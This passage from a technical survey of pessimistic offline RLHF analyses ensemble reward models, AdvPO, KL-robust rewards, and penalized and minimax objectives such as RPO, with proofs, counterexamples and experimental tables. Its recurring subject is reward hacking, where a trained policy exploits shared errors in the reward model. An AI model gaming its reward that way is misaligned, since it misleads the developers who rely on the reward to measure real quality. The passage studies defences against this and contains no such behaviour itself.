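To handle several rewards, Fisch and colleagues claim that the pessimistic objective has a simple solution. Among the policies that are best for the individual members, the learner should pick the one with the smallest KL(π_ref ‖ π). Their proof exchanges the maximum and the minimum. After the exchange, the learner looks for the reward under which even the best policy gains least over the reference policy. Averaging the formula r = β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z over reference responses gives this gain:

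J*(r) − E_ref[r(x,y)] = β · E[KL(π_ref ‖ π_r)].

However, the exchange requires a convex set of rewards, and a finite list isn't convex. Suppose there are two responses, the reference policy gives each probability one half, β = 1, and the two members assign rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1). Any other policy does worse than the reference policy under one of the members, so the exact solution is the reference policy, with a worst-case value of 0. The claimed solution is the best policy for one member, which gives that member's higher-reward response a probability of 0.73 and has a worst-case value of −0.34. Adding all weighted averages of the members to the set fixes the argument. Here, the equal-weight average is a constant reward, whose best policy is the reference policy.

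The loss that Fisch and colleagues use in training is

minᵢ L(rᵢ,π) + γ · E[KL(π_ref ‖ π)].

With a single member, they show that this loss corresponds to pessimism over all rewards whose gaps are close to that member's in mean square. The argument holds because the set of such rewards is convex. With several members, the minimum lets the policy match whichever member is easiest to match in each mini-batch, and only the KL term favors cautious members.

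The main experiment used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries. Fisch and colleagues relabeled it with an "oracle" reward model and selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won 20% to 80% of the time. From each set they drew five subsets in which longer summaries won at different rates, and trained one ensemble member on each. The oracle preferred longer summaries, so training sets that favored short ones were harder. On those sets, every method with distillation beat DPO and its variant IPO, and the ensemble generally did best. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the time, distilling a single reward model worked best.

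On Anthropic's Helpfulness data with no added bias, the ensemble method beat DPO in 49.7% of comparisons and lost in 46.9%, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge.

### An ellipsoid in the last layer

The worst-case formula for linear rewards covers infinitely many rewards without a search. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, apply it to a trained reward model. Such a model turns a prompt and response into an embedding e(x,y) and scores it as φ̂ᵀe(x,y), where φ̂ holds the weights of the last layer. Their method, AdvPO, keeps the embedding fixed and lets only the weights vary:

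max over π of min over ‖φ − φ̂‖_M ≤ b of ( φᵀg − β · E[KL(π ‖ π_ref)] ).

Here g is the average embedding of the policy's responses minus that of a set of reference responses. M is the sum of eeᵀ over both responses in every comparison, plus a small multiple of the identity. The inner minimum of φᵀg is φ̂ᵀg − b‖g‖_{M⁻¹}, so the learner can improve the policy by ordinary gradient ascent.

AdvPO's matrix M differs from the one in pessimistic MLE, which uses the difference between the two embeddings in a pair. As a result, AdvPO can be overconfident about features on which paired responses always agree. Suppose tone is +1 for both responses in half of 1,000 comparisons and −1 for both in the rest. The comparisons then give no information about how much people value tone, yet the entry for tone in M is about 2,000, so the width for one unit of tone is only 0.022b. With differences and an identity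 term of weight 1, the width would be b, about 45 times larger.

Zhang and colleagues derive their uncertainty estimate by assuming that the network is infinitely wide. Their bound on the reward error also includes a constant of unspecified size. They drop it because it doesn't affect which responses look more uncertain, but omitting it could make the guarantee overstate the worst-case improvement over the baseline by up to twice the constant. They chose b² from 1, 5, 10 and 15, based on the validation reward and whether uncertainty stayed stable during training.

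They also prove that AdvPO is less pessimistic than penalizing each response separately. For a given ellipsoid and baseline, the gap in pessimism is the difference between the averaged and per-response penalties described earlier. They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on TL;DR and on Anthropic HH, a dataset of conversations with an assistant. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses in both orders, and human annotators decided the cases where its verdicts were ties or disagreed.

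| AdvPO compared with | Anthropic HH: wins / losses | TL;DR: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31% / 20% | 75% / 18% |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5% / 25% | 55% / 39% |
| Per-response penalty from the same estimate | 36% / 24.5% | 67% / 30% |
| Ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models | 43% / 30.5% | 77% / 20% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5% / 30.5% | 74% / 17% |

AdvPO won every comparison, but much of its advantage on TL;DR seems to come from the reference responses. The per-response method didn't use them, so its losses to AdvPO don't show how much averaging the penalty helps. Against PPO with reference responses, AdvPO led by 16 points on TL;DR, with a standard error of about 10 points because the test used only 100 prompts.

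*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures uncertainty in a different layer of the reward model, an information bottleneck meant to keep what predicts preferences and discard everything else about the text. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that exploited the reward model were outliers in this layer. The method therefore penalizes the Mahalanobis distance ‖z − μ‖_{Σ⁻¹} between a response's latent vector z and those of the supervised model's responses, which have mean μ and covariance Σ.

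The paper presents this penalty as equivalent to pessimistic reinforcement learning in the latent space. The distance has the same form as the per-response penalty for linear rewards, with μ as the baseline. But Σ describes which responses the supervised model tends to produce, while the uncertainty in a learned reward depends on which responses annotators compared. The two roughly agree if the supervised model wrote both responses in every pair and the latent vectors vary little with the prompt. If other models wrote the compared responses, the penalty can discourage a response even when the data determine its reward well.

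### A distribution for each reward

Instead of a set, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from a probability distribution p over the reward of each response. An adversary may replace p with another distribution Q but pays for the change in KL divergence:

r̃ = min over Q of ( E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) ).

To solve this, let Q* be p reweighted by exp(−r/β) and renormalized. Substituting log p = log Q* + r/β + log E_p[exp(−r/β)] into the KL term gives

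E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) = β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

The minimum is at Q = Q*, and the effective reward is

r̃ = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

All three ensemble rules follow from this formula. If the rewards have mean μ and variance σ², then for large β

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β) + smaller terms.

As β approaches infinity, r̃ approaches the mean. If p is Gaussian, the smaller terms are exactly zero, which gives the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). For an ensemble of k equally weighted members, r̃ lies between the lowest score and the lowest score plus β log k, so it approaches the lowest score as β approaches zero.

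Suppose three members score one response 5, 4 and 0, and another 2.2, 2.0 and 1.8. The first has the higher mean, but one member scores it far lower than the other two do.

| β | Disputed response, r̃ | Disputed response, μ − σ²/(2β) | Agreed response, r̃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinite (mean) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 2.76 | 2.77 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 2.38 | 2.42 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.07 | 0.67 | 1.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | −1.67 | 1.97 |
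| 0.1 | 0.11 | −20.33 | 1.90 |
| towards 0 (minimum) | 0 | no limit | 1.80 |

The preferred response changes at β ≈ 2.4. When β is below about 0.8, the variance formula scores the disputed response lower than any ensemble member does. Hahami and colleagues point out this defect but still recommend the variance formula as the default because small ensembles give poor estimates of the higher-order terms. The variance estimate is also poor, since its relative standard error for Gaussian scores from k members is √(2/(k − 1)), or 71% with five members and 100% with three.

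Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the adversary and for the policy's KL penalty, which leaves one less setting to tune, though they note that the two weights need not be equal. Their paper has no experiments. In PPO runs with a KL weight of 0.01, λ = 0.1 worked for Coste and colleagues, while the formula gives λ = 50. *A Unifying Lens* suggests that a freely tuned λ may compensate for a variance that doesn't match the model's real error.

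A reward model can also predict its own uncertainty. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) describes a network that outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each response's reward. During training, the method estimates the uncertainty of each new reward distribution by comparing it with recently stored ones, then subtracts a multiple of that estimate from the reward.

If one of k members scores a response correctly, the effective reward r̃ exceeds the true reward by at most β log k, because the adversary can put all its weight on that member for a penalty of β log k. With three members and β = 0.1, the excess is at most 0.11. The bound does not apply if every member overrates the response.

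### When all members make the same mistake

Five neural networks will almost never include r*, so the guarantee depends on at least one of them not overrating the policy relative to the baseline. Suppose the members' errors in this comparison are Gaussian with mean zero for a fixed policy. If the errors are independent, all five members overrate the policy with probability 1/32, or 3%. If half of each error's variance comes from a component common to all members, the probability is 1/(k + 1) for k members, which is 17% for five, and reducing it to 3% takes 31 members. These figures apply to a policy chosen without using the ensemble. Training favors policies that every member rates highly, which makes a joint overestimate more likely.

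Ensemble members trained on the same comparisons tend to be misled by the same chance outcomes. In the three-response example, response 3 won its only comparison by chance. Five networks trained on all the data will tend to rate it near 5, whatever their seeds, so the worst-case rule also chooses it. If each member instead trained on a random resample of the 1,001 comparisons, it would miss that comparison with probability 0.37, and at least one of five members would miss it with probability 0.90. Coste and colleagues still trained every member on all the data, because reward models trained on less data were less accurate.

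To see what a common error does to the guarantee, write each member as rᵢ = r* + s + eᵢ, where s(x,y) is the error they share. The variance across members doesn't depend on s, while the mean, the minimum and the effective reward all rise by exactly s. The policy therefore trains as if r* + s were the true reward. If the original lower bound holds for r* + s, then

V(π̂,r*) ≥ V_min(π̂) − ( E_π̂[s] − E_base[s] ).

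The term in parentheses is the amount by which the shared error favors the trained policy over the baseline. Pessimism had removed a term of this kind from the bound for ordinary RLHF. Adding members with the same error doesn't reduce it, but a KL penalty limits it. If s never exceeds s_max in size and the baseline is the reference policy, the term is at most s_max · √(2·KL), by Pinsker's inequality. At a KL divergence of 2, this limit reaches 2s_max, the largest value the term could take without any penalty. The limit is therefore uninformative over most of the range in the PPO plots of Coste and colleagues, which extend to a KL divergence of 150.

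Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Hahami and colleagues summarize those results as showing that ensemble members can share failure modes, and that the worst-case rule can do worse than the mean when the ensemble is small or its members are correlated.

The rewards in an ellipsoid also share errors, even though there are infinitely many of them. If two responses have the same embedding, every φ gives them the same score. So if the embedding doesn't distinguish a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, no reward in the ellipsoid can score the wrong one lower.

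If the developer knows what error the ensemble members share, deliberately varying their training data can keep them from all making it. When Fisch and colleagues trained on data that favored short summaries, the policy often matched an ensemble member trained on data that favored long ones. They saw no gain from an ensemble of checkpoints from a single training run, which had all learned from the same biased data.

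## Turning the confidence constraint into a likelihood penalty

Ensembles and last-layer ellipsoids make the worst reward easy to find by leaving out most of the reward class. In an appendix on running FREEHAND in practice, Zhan and colleagues instead keep the whole class and replace the hard limit on ℓ(r) with a penalty.

### A price on poor fit

As before, V(π,r) is the policy's value minus the baseline's average reward. For a fixed policy, FREEHAND minimizes V(π,r) over the rewards with ℓ(r) ≤ ℓ(r̂) + ζ. Lagrangian relaxation replaces this limit with a price λ ≥ 0 per unit of loss:

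L(π,λ) = min over r ∈ 𝒢 of ( V(π,r) + λ·[ℓ(r) − ℓ(r̂) − ζ] ).

The bracket is zero or negative for every r in the confidence set, so L(π,λ) never exceeds the worst-case value V_min(π). If the reward class is convex and ζ is positive, some λ makes the two equal, but each policy may need a different λ.

Zhan and colleagues use one fixed λ for all policies. The terms λζ and λℓ(r̂) are then the same for every policy and drop out. Writing λ as 1/α gives the penalized objective:

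π̂ = argmax over π of min over r ∈ 𝒢 of ( V(π,r) + ℓ(r)/α ).

The learner no longer needs r̂ or ζ, and can train the policy and the reward network by alternating gradient steps. For a reward step, it samples one response y from the policy, one response y′ from the baseline and one logged comparison i, and moves the network's parameters against

∇r(x,y) − ∇r(x,y′) + (N/α)·∇ℓᵢ(r),

where ℓᵢ is the loss on comparison i. (Zhan and colleagues leave out the factor N, which amounts to penalizing the average loss instead of the sum.) They take the approach from work by Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), who used it to make Uehara and Sun's algorithm practical, and expect the same practical lessons to apply to preferences.

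The penalty does not always make the worst reward easier to find. In the MAX-CUT construction, every setting of the network's weights fits the data equally well, so the penalty is constant and the search is as hard as before. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) note in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* that the sample complexity of this variant (how many comparisons it needs) was unknown, and prove a bound for a version with a KL penalty.

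### A different radius for each policy

Let r_π be the reward that minimizes the penalized value of π, and let δ(π,α) = ℓ(r_π) − ℓ(r̂) be its excess loss. Any reward that fits at least as well as r_π must give π at least as high a value, because otherwise its penalized value would be lower than that of r_π. So r_π is the worst reward for π in a confidence set with slack δ(π,α). Cen and colleagues use this to argue that the penalized objective is pessimistic without an explicit estimate of uncertainty.

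They also write the penalized problem as maximizing the worst-case value over these policy-dependent sets. The two problems have the same least favourable reward for each policy, but their values differ by δ(π,α)/α plus a constant. Since δ(π,α) varies with the policy, the two problems can have different solutions.

A quadratic approximation to the loss shows how the penalty changes the scores. Let s be the standard error of a policy's estimated value. Lowering that value by t then requires a reward with an excess loss of at least t²/(2s²). With a fixed slack ζ, the adversary lowers the value by t = s√(2ζ). With a fixed penalty weight 1/α, it minimizes −t + t²/(2αs²), which gives t = αs². The score then falls by only αs²/2, because the penalty adds back the other half. The radius, which is the excess loss of the reward the adversary chooses, is α²s²/2. The table uses ζ = 4.5 and α = 10.

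| Standard error s | Deduction with fixed slack | Deduction with fixed price | Radius δ(π,α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 4.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 18 |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 50 |

A fixed slack deducts a multiple of the standard error s, whereas a fixed penalty weight deducts a multiple of s². The penalized objective therefore deducts less from policies that the data cover well and more from policies that they cover poorly. At s = 0.3 both methods use the same confidence set, but the fixed penalty weight deducts half as much. Maximizing the worst-case value over the policy-dependent confidence sets would deduct αs², the same as doubling α in the penalized objective.

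If the reward class is convex and the policy may randomize, the penalized solution π̂ also solves a constrained problem. There is then a least favourable reward r̃ under which π̂ is the best policy. The worst-case value of π̂ over the smallest confidence set containing r̃ is its value under r̃. No other policy has a higher worst-case value over this set, because none has a higher value under r̃. Varying α therefore produces the same policies as varying the slack. But the slack that corresponds to a given α depends on the data, so the learner finds it only after training.

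### Rewards that no price selects

With a nonconvex class, such as neural networks of a fixed size, this correspondence can fail. Suppose the class contains three rewards, which for some policy have the following losses and values:

| Reward | Excess loss | Policy's value |
|---|---|---|
| a (best fit) | 0 | 1.0 |
| b | 2 | 0.8 |
| c | 6 | −1.0 |

On a plot with loss on the horizontal axis and value on the vertical axis, minimizing the value plus 1/α times the loss means raising a line of slope −1/α from below until it touches a point. At a loss of 2, the line from a to c has height 0.33 and b lies above it at 0.8, so the rising line always touches a or c before b. The least favourable reward is a when α is below 3 and c when α is above 3, so the radius jumps from 0 to 6 at α = 3.

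With a slack of 3, the confidence set contains a and b, and the worst-case value is 0.8. The best lower bound over all λ is 0, at λ = 1/3. This difference of 0.8 is called a duality gap. L is still a valid lower bound, but it is much more pessimistic than the constrained worst-case value.

### A guarantee without a confidence set

Liu and colleagues bound the performance of the penalized method directly, so their guarantee holds even if the two forms are not equivalent. It assumes that the reward class contains r*, all rewards lie between 0 and r_max, and the solver finds the exact optimum. The proof below follows theirs but uses a finite class of M functions and slightly different constants.

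Start with the penalized minimum for π̂. It can't exceed the value at r*, because r* is in the class. It is also at least as high as the minimum for any target policy π_tar, because π̂ has the highest minimum. Therefore

V(π̂,r*) + ℓ(r*)/α ≥ min over r of ( V(π_tar,r) + ℓ(r)/α ).

Rearranging gives

V(π_tar,r*) − V(π̂,r*) ≤ max over r of ( V(π_tar,r*) − V(π_tar,r) + [ℓ(r*) − ℓ(r)]/α ).

As in the proof for FREEHAND, the right-hand side no longer involves π̂. It is large only if some reward function gives the target policy too low a value and still fits the data well.

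Next, relate the likelihood to errors in the reward. Let D_r be the root-mean-square error in the reward gaps under r, over pairs drawn from the data distribution. For one comparison, consider the square root of the probability of the outcome under r divided by its probability under r*. When r* generates the outcomes, this has an average of 1 minus the squared Hellinger distance between the two sets of choice probabilities. That squared distance is at least half the squared difference in the winning probability, and so on average at least D_r²/(2κ²), where κ is the constant from FREEHAND's bound. Over N independent comparisons, the average of the product is at most exp(−N·D_r²/(2κ²)). Markov's inequality, applied to all M functions, then gives with probability at least 1 − δ

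ℓ(r*) − ℓ(r) ≤ 2·log(M/δ) − N·D_r²/κ² for every r.

So a reward with large errors on the data distribution has a high loss, apart from an allowance for chance.

Finally, the definition of the coverage coefficient C gives V(π_tar,r*) − V(π_tar,r) ≤ C·D_r. The gap is therefore at most the maximum over D ≥ 0 of

C·D − N·D²/(ακ²) + 2·log(M/δ)/α.

The first term grows with the error and the second falls with its square. Completing the square, C·D − b·D² = C²/(4b) − b·(D − C/(2b))², which is never more than C²/(4b). With b = N/(ακ²), the result is

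V(π_tar,r*) − V(π̂,r*) ≤ ακ²C²/(4N) + 2·log(M/δ)/α.

The first and second terms are the performance lost from too much and too little pessimism, respectively. The argument doesn't require a convex reward class or a KL penalty, so with β = 0 it also gives a bound for Zhan and colleagues' variant.

Liu and colleagues measure performance by average true reward, without the KL penalty, which adds at most β·E[KL(π_tar ‖ π_ref)] to the gap. They set β = 1/√N so that this term also shrinks as the dataset grows. They write the objective with the average loss and a weight η = α/N on value, and choose

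η = √(24·log(M/δ)/N) / (1 + exp(r_max))².

For infinite classes, M is a covering number, the number of functions needed to approximate every reward in the class to within 1/(6N(1 + exp(r_max))). With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap in average true reward is then at most

( 0.61·(1 + exp(r_max))²·(C² + 1)·√(log(M/δ)) + E[KL(π_tar ‖ π_ref)] ) / √N.

With 60,000 comparisons, the KL term alone is 0.41 for a target at a KL divergence of 100 from the reference policy. The exponential factor is larger than necessary. At r_max = 5, it is about 22,000, while κ in the derivation above is about 150.

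### The cost of not knowing the coverage

The bound for FREEHAND grows in proportion to C, but this one contains C². The difference comes from the choice of α. The sum of the two error terms is smallest when they are equal, at

α = (2/(κC))·√(2N·log(M/δ)), where the bound is C·κ·√(2·log(M/δ)/N).

This bound is again linear in C, but the learner doesn't know C because it depends on r* and the target policy. If the learner sets C = 1 in the formula for α, the bound becomes (C² + 1)/2 times κ·√(2·log(M/δ)/N). For a target with C = 10, this factor is 50.5 instead of 10, so the same guarantee needs about 25 times as much data. Even a rough guess at C helps a lot, because being wrong by a factor of 2 in either direction raises the bound by 25%, while being wrong by a factor of 10 makes it about five times as large.

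Under the quadratic approximation, a fixed penalty weight α can cause such losses. Suppose a policy has an estimated value of 4 with a standard error of 1, a baseline has value 0, and the learner uses the policy with probability w and the baseline otherwise. With a fixed slack of 4.5, the score is 4w − 3w, which is highest at w = 1. With α = 10, the score is 4w − 5w², which is highest at w = 0.4, so the learner gives up 60% of the estimated gain. With α = 3, the score is again highest at w = 1.

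FREEHAND's slack doesn't depend on C, so a single confidence set works for every target. The penalized method can have the same advantage if the learner maximizes L(π,λ) over both the policy and λ. In a gradient method, this means raising λ when the adversary's reward has an excess loss above ζ and lowering it when the excess loss is below ζ. Suppose ζ = 2·log(M/δ), which is enough to put r* in the confidence set under the likelihood bound above. Then V(π̂,r*) is at least the learner's maximum of L, which is at least L(π_tar,λ) for every λ, including the best one for the target. Completing the square as before gives

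V(π_tar,r*) − V(π̂,r*) ≤ 2·C·κ·√(log(M/δ)/N)

for every target at once, even if the class is not convex. But the learner has to fit r̂ and choose ζ again, and the result still assumes exact optimization.

### Choosing the weight

One can think of α as a number of comparisons. Multiplying the penalized objective by α gives αV(π,r) + ℓ(r). Changing the reward gap in a comparison by one unit changes the loss on that comparison by at most 1. So if lowering some reward by one unit reduces αV by more than the number of comparisons that involve that reward, the adversary will lower it to the limit, whatever the outcomes of those comparisons.

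The earlier three-response example, in which response 3 won its only comparison by luck, illustrates this. As before, β = 0 and the baseline always gives response 2, but the learner may now randomize. The true rewards are 1, 0 and 0, so the policy's average true reward equals its probability of giving response 1.

| α | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Excess loss of the least favourable reward |
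|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.02 | 2.9 |
| 300 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.002 | 112 |

Up to α = 0.5, the learner always gives response 3. Above that, it gives response 3 with probability 1/(2α), at which the least favourable reward is equal for responses 1 and 3. If it gave response 3 more often, the adversary would choose a lower reward for response 3 than for response 1. When α exceeds 231, the learner starts to return to the baseline. Response 1 won 731 of its 1,000 comparisons with response 2, which is 231 more than an even split, and a larger α can cancel that evidence.

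As α approaches zero, the method reduces to ordinary RLHF, and the second error term in the bound grows without limit. As α grows, the likelihood matters less, and the minimum ranges over nearly the whole reward class. If β = 0 and the class contains every function with values between 0 and r_max, the policy approaches the baseline as α grows.

In both the theorem of Liu and colleagues and a result by Cen and colleagues for linear rewards, α grows in proportion to √N, so the weight on value relative to the average loss shrinks. Cen and colleagues use α = √N, which is about 32 in this example and gives an average true reward of 0.98. With a million reward functions and δ = 0.05, the formula of Liu and colleagues gives α ≈ 0.03, and the learner then always chooses response 3. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its bound for this dataset is in the thousands, while rewards can't exceed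 5. With C = 1 and κ in place of the larger constant used by Liu and colleagues, the formula derived above gives α ≈ 2.4 and an average true reward of 0.80.

In practice, developers tune the weight. Liu and colleagues trained two models of about 7 billion parameters with the single training loss derived in the next section, and used held-out data to choose η = 0.005 for both. One dataset had about 60,000 prompts and the other about 7,000. With one comparison per prompt, α was about 300 for the larger dataset and 35 for the smaller. Under the theorem's scaling, η would have been about three times as large for the smaller dataset as for the larger.

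Held-out comparisons are an imperfect guide to choosing α because they come from the same distribution as the training data. They rarely include the responses whose rewards are most uncertain, which are the ones where pessimism matters most. Labeling new responses from policies trained with different values of α would test the choice more directly, but no new labels are available in offline learning.

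## Exchanging the maximum and the minimum to get a single training loss

With the penalized objective, the learner still has to find a new worst reward for every policy it considers. Liu and colleagues avoid this search by reversing the order of the two optimizations. The learner then looks for a single reward, and the best policy for that reward has a closed form. The resulting method, regularized preference optimization (RPO), is DPO with one extra term in the loss.

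### From two players to one loss

Multiplying the penalized objective by α gives

max over π of min over r of ( α·V(π,r) + ℓ(r) ), where V(π,r) = J(r,π) − E_base[r(x,y′)].

Exchanging the two operations gives

min over r of max over π of ( α·V(π,r) + ℓ(r) ).

The policy now responds to a reward that is already fixed, so the inner problem is ordinary KL-regularized RLHF. Only J depends on π, and its largest value is J*(r) = β·E[log Z(r,x)]. What remains is a minimization over rewards alone:

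min over r of ( α·( β·E[log Z(r,x)] − E_base[r(x,y′)] ) + ℓ(r) ).

Next, replace the reward by its own best policy, using r = β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z. The baseline responses answer the same prompts as the policy's, so the two log Z terms cancel and the inner bracket becomes

−β·E_base[log π_r(y′|x)] + β·E_base[log π_ref(y′|x)].

The second of these terms doesn't depend on r, so it drops out. In ℓ, the log Z terms cancel as they do in the derivation of DPO, which turns ℓ(r) into ℓ_DPO(π_r). The reward now appears only through its best policy, so the learner can train the policy directly:

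min over π of ( ℓ_DPO(π) + αβ · E_base[−log π(y′|x)] ).

The added term is an SFT loss on baseline responses. A policy that gives those responses high probability corresponds to a reward under which even the best policy gains little over the baseline. As α grows, the method turns into imitation of the baseline.

In their experiments, Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses as the baseline. When the loss is averaged over comparisons, the weight on −log π(y⁺|x) is ηβ, where η = α/N. The DPO loss already requires log π(y⁺|x), so the extra term adds almost no computation.

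### What the extra term does to the gradient

Write h(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) for the policy's implicit reward, and let s = σ(h(x,y⁻) − h(x,y⁺)), which is large when the policy ranks the pair wrongly. For one comparison, gradient descent on the RPO loss moves the parameters along

β·s·( ∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x) ) + ηβ·∇log π(y⁺|x).

Without the last term, this is the DPO loss. For a given pair, the DPO step is always in the direction of the winner's gradient minus the loser's, and β affects only the step's length. The SFT term adds more of the winner's gradient, which changes the direction.

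At the start of DPO training, π equals π_ref, so s is one half for every pair and β only rescales the gradient over the dataset. Later, s depends on β and differs between pairs, so β also affects which pairs dominate the gradient and how far the policy moves before the gradient becomes small. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that one DPO run on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with β = 0.05 collapsed into counting sequences or endless repetition, and the researchers had to raise β to 0.2.

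The SFT term also gains influence during training because its weight stays fixed while s shrinks as the policy learns to rank the pairs correctly. With η = 0.005, it pushes up the winner's probability more strongly than the DPO term does once the implicit reward gap exceeds about 5.3. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) criticizes this, arguing that a dominant SFT term moves the model away from the reference policy and raises the risk of overfitting.

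Liu and colleagues illustrate the benefit with one prompt and three responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The dataset has a single comparison, in which a beats b. Since a and b have equal reference probabilities, the DPO loss is

log( 1 + (π(b)/π(a))^β ).

It is lowest whenever π(b) = 0 and π(a) > 0, no matter how the probability is split between a and c. One solution gives a and c probability one half each, and its average true reward is 0.5, worse than the reference policy's 0.675. The SFT term −log π(a) is smallest at π(a) = 1, so RPO's only solution always outputs a.

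The example shows that the DPO loss permits a bad policy, but whether training reaches it depends on the model. If each response has its own adjustable score and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, a DPO step raises the score of a, lowers that of b by the same amount and leaves that of c unchanged. Starting from the reference policy, the probability of c then falls towards zero even without an SFT term. A neural network shares parameters between responses, so a step that makes b less likely can also make a less likely if the two are similar, and the lost probability can go to c.

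### When the exchange is valid

For any objective, the min-max value is at least as high as the max-min value, because the policy is chosen after the reward is fixed. The derivation requires the two values to be equal, which Liu and colleagues obtain from Ky Fan's 1953 minimax theorem. The policy side meets the theorem's conditions because the learner may choose any policy within the reference policy's support, and the objective is concave in π, since it is a linear term minus a convex KL penalty.

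The conditions on the reward class are more demanding. The class must be compact, which in practice means closed and bounded. The objective φ(π,r) = α·V(π,r) + ℓ(r) must also be convex-like in r. This means that for any two rewards r₁ and r₂ in the class and any weight w between 0 and 1, the class contains a reward r₃ with

φ(π,r₃) ≤ w·φ(π,r₁) + (1 − w)·φ(π,r₂) for every policy π.

A convex class, such as linear rewards with a convex set of weights, satisfies this because the weighted average of r₁ and r₂ can serve as r₃.

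Equal values alone don't guarantee that the policy from the min-max problem solves the original one. Let π̂ be the max-min policy and r̃ the min-max reward. Then

max over π of φ(π,r̃) ≥ φ(π̂,r̃) ≥ min over r of φ(π̂,r).

The left end is the min-max value and the right end is the max-min value. If they are equal, then π̂ must be a best policy for r̃. The KL penalty makes the best policy for any reward unique, so π̂ is the policy that RPO returns. Under these conditions, the bound for the penalized objective in the previous section also holds for RPO.

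### Two rewards that break it

This exchange fails for the rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1) if the comparisons split evenly, and a similar exchange by Fisch and colleagues fails for the same pair. As before, the max-min learner keeps the reference policy, which gives each response probability one half, and earns 0.5 whichever reward is true.

The min-max learner must choose one of the two rewards. Both fit the data equally well and offer the same gain over the baseline, so the choice is arbitrary. The learner then plays the best policy for the chosen reward.

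| KL weight β | Probability of the favored response | Average true reward if the other reward is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |

An exact tie isn't necessary for this. If the comparisons slightly favored one reward, the min-max learner would commit to it just as fully.

Adding the average reward, (0.5, 0.5), to the class again fixes the example. This reward offers no gain over the baseline and fits an even split better than the other two rewards, with a loss of 0.69 per comparison instead of 0.81. The min-max learner therefore selects it and returns the reference policy. With β = 0 this fix would fail, because every policy is optimal for a constant reward and nothing would make the learner choose the safe one.

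Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that this kind of failure can occur with a dataset of any size. Their reward class contains the true reward and one false reward. On one of two prompts, a safe response scores 0.5 under both rewards. Two rare responses score 1 and 0 under the true reward, and 0 and 1 under the false one. A fourth response scores 0 under both. The reference policy gives the safe response probability 1/2 and each rare response probability 1/(2N).

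With probability at least 0.06, none of the N comparisons includes a rare response. The data then fit both rewards equally well, the possible gain over the baseline is the same for both, and the min-max learner may pick the false one. If it does, with 1,000 comparisons and β = 0.05, its policy gives the worthless rare response 96% of the time on this prompt, for an average reward of 0.02. The max-min policy for the same data gives the safe response more than 99% of the time, for an average reward of 0.5.

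Huang and colleagues prove that when β is at most 1/(2 log N), the min-max policy can lose at least 1/16 of a unit of reward compared with always giving the safe response, whatever the value of α. This loss doesn't shrink as N grows, even though the data cover the safe response well. For larger β, the loss is still at least of order 1/log N, because the KL penalty keeps the policy too close to the reference. Liu and colleagues' theorem sets β = 1/√N, which falls in the range with the constant loss for any N above about 75.

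The theorem assumes that ties go against the learner. If a coin flip decided them instead, the failure would be half as frequent but just as large.

### Whether a language model meets the conditions

RPO uses the rewards implied by its trainable policies, β log(π/π_ref), instead of an explicit reward class, so the conditions become conditions on the set of policies that the network can represent. For two policies π₁ and π₂, the equal-weight average of their implied rewards is β log(√(π₁π₂)/π_ref), and the best policy for that average is proportional to their geometric mean, √(π₁π₂). So for the reward class to be convex, apart from constants that depend only on the prompt, the network must be able to represent the normalized geometric mean, with any weights, of any two policies it can represent.

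Policies that score whole responses linearly in fixed features can do this by averaging their weights. Language models generally can't, because, as with reward networks, the average may need a larger network. Even a network large enough to contain both policies' networks isn't enough, because a language model normalizes its probabilities at each token, while the geometric mean must be normalized once over complete responses. Multiplying token-by-token geometric means therefore generally gives a different distribution.

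The convex-like condition is weaker than convexity, but it allows little extra room. Let d(x,y) be the difference between r₃ and the average of r₁ and r₂. Rearranging the condition shows that, for every policy, the average of d over the policy's responses may exceed its average over the baseline's responses by at most

( average of ℓ(r₁) and ℓ(r₂) − ℓ(r₃) ) / α.

So r₃ may overrate some responses only to the extent that it fits the data better than r₁ and r₂ do on average. If r₁ and r₂ agree on every logged comparison, averaging them doesn't improve the fit, so r₃ can't overrate any response relative to the baseline unless it fits better for some other reason. Pessimism is needed for exactly such pairs of rewards, which agree on the data but disagree elsewhere.

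Compactness is also doubtful, because the theory assumes that rewards lie between 0 and r_max but the RPO loss doesn't enforce this. In the example with a, b and c, the loss keeps falling as π(b) approaches zero and b's implicit reward goes to minus infinity.

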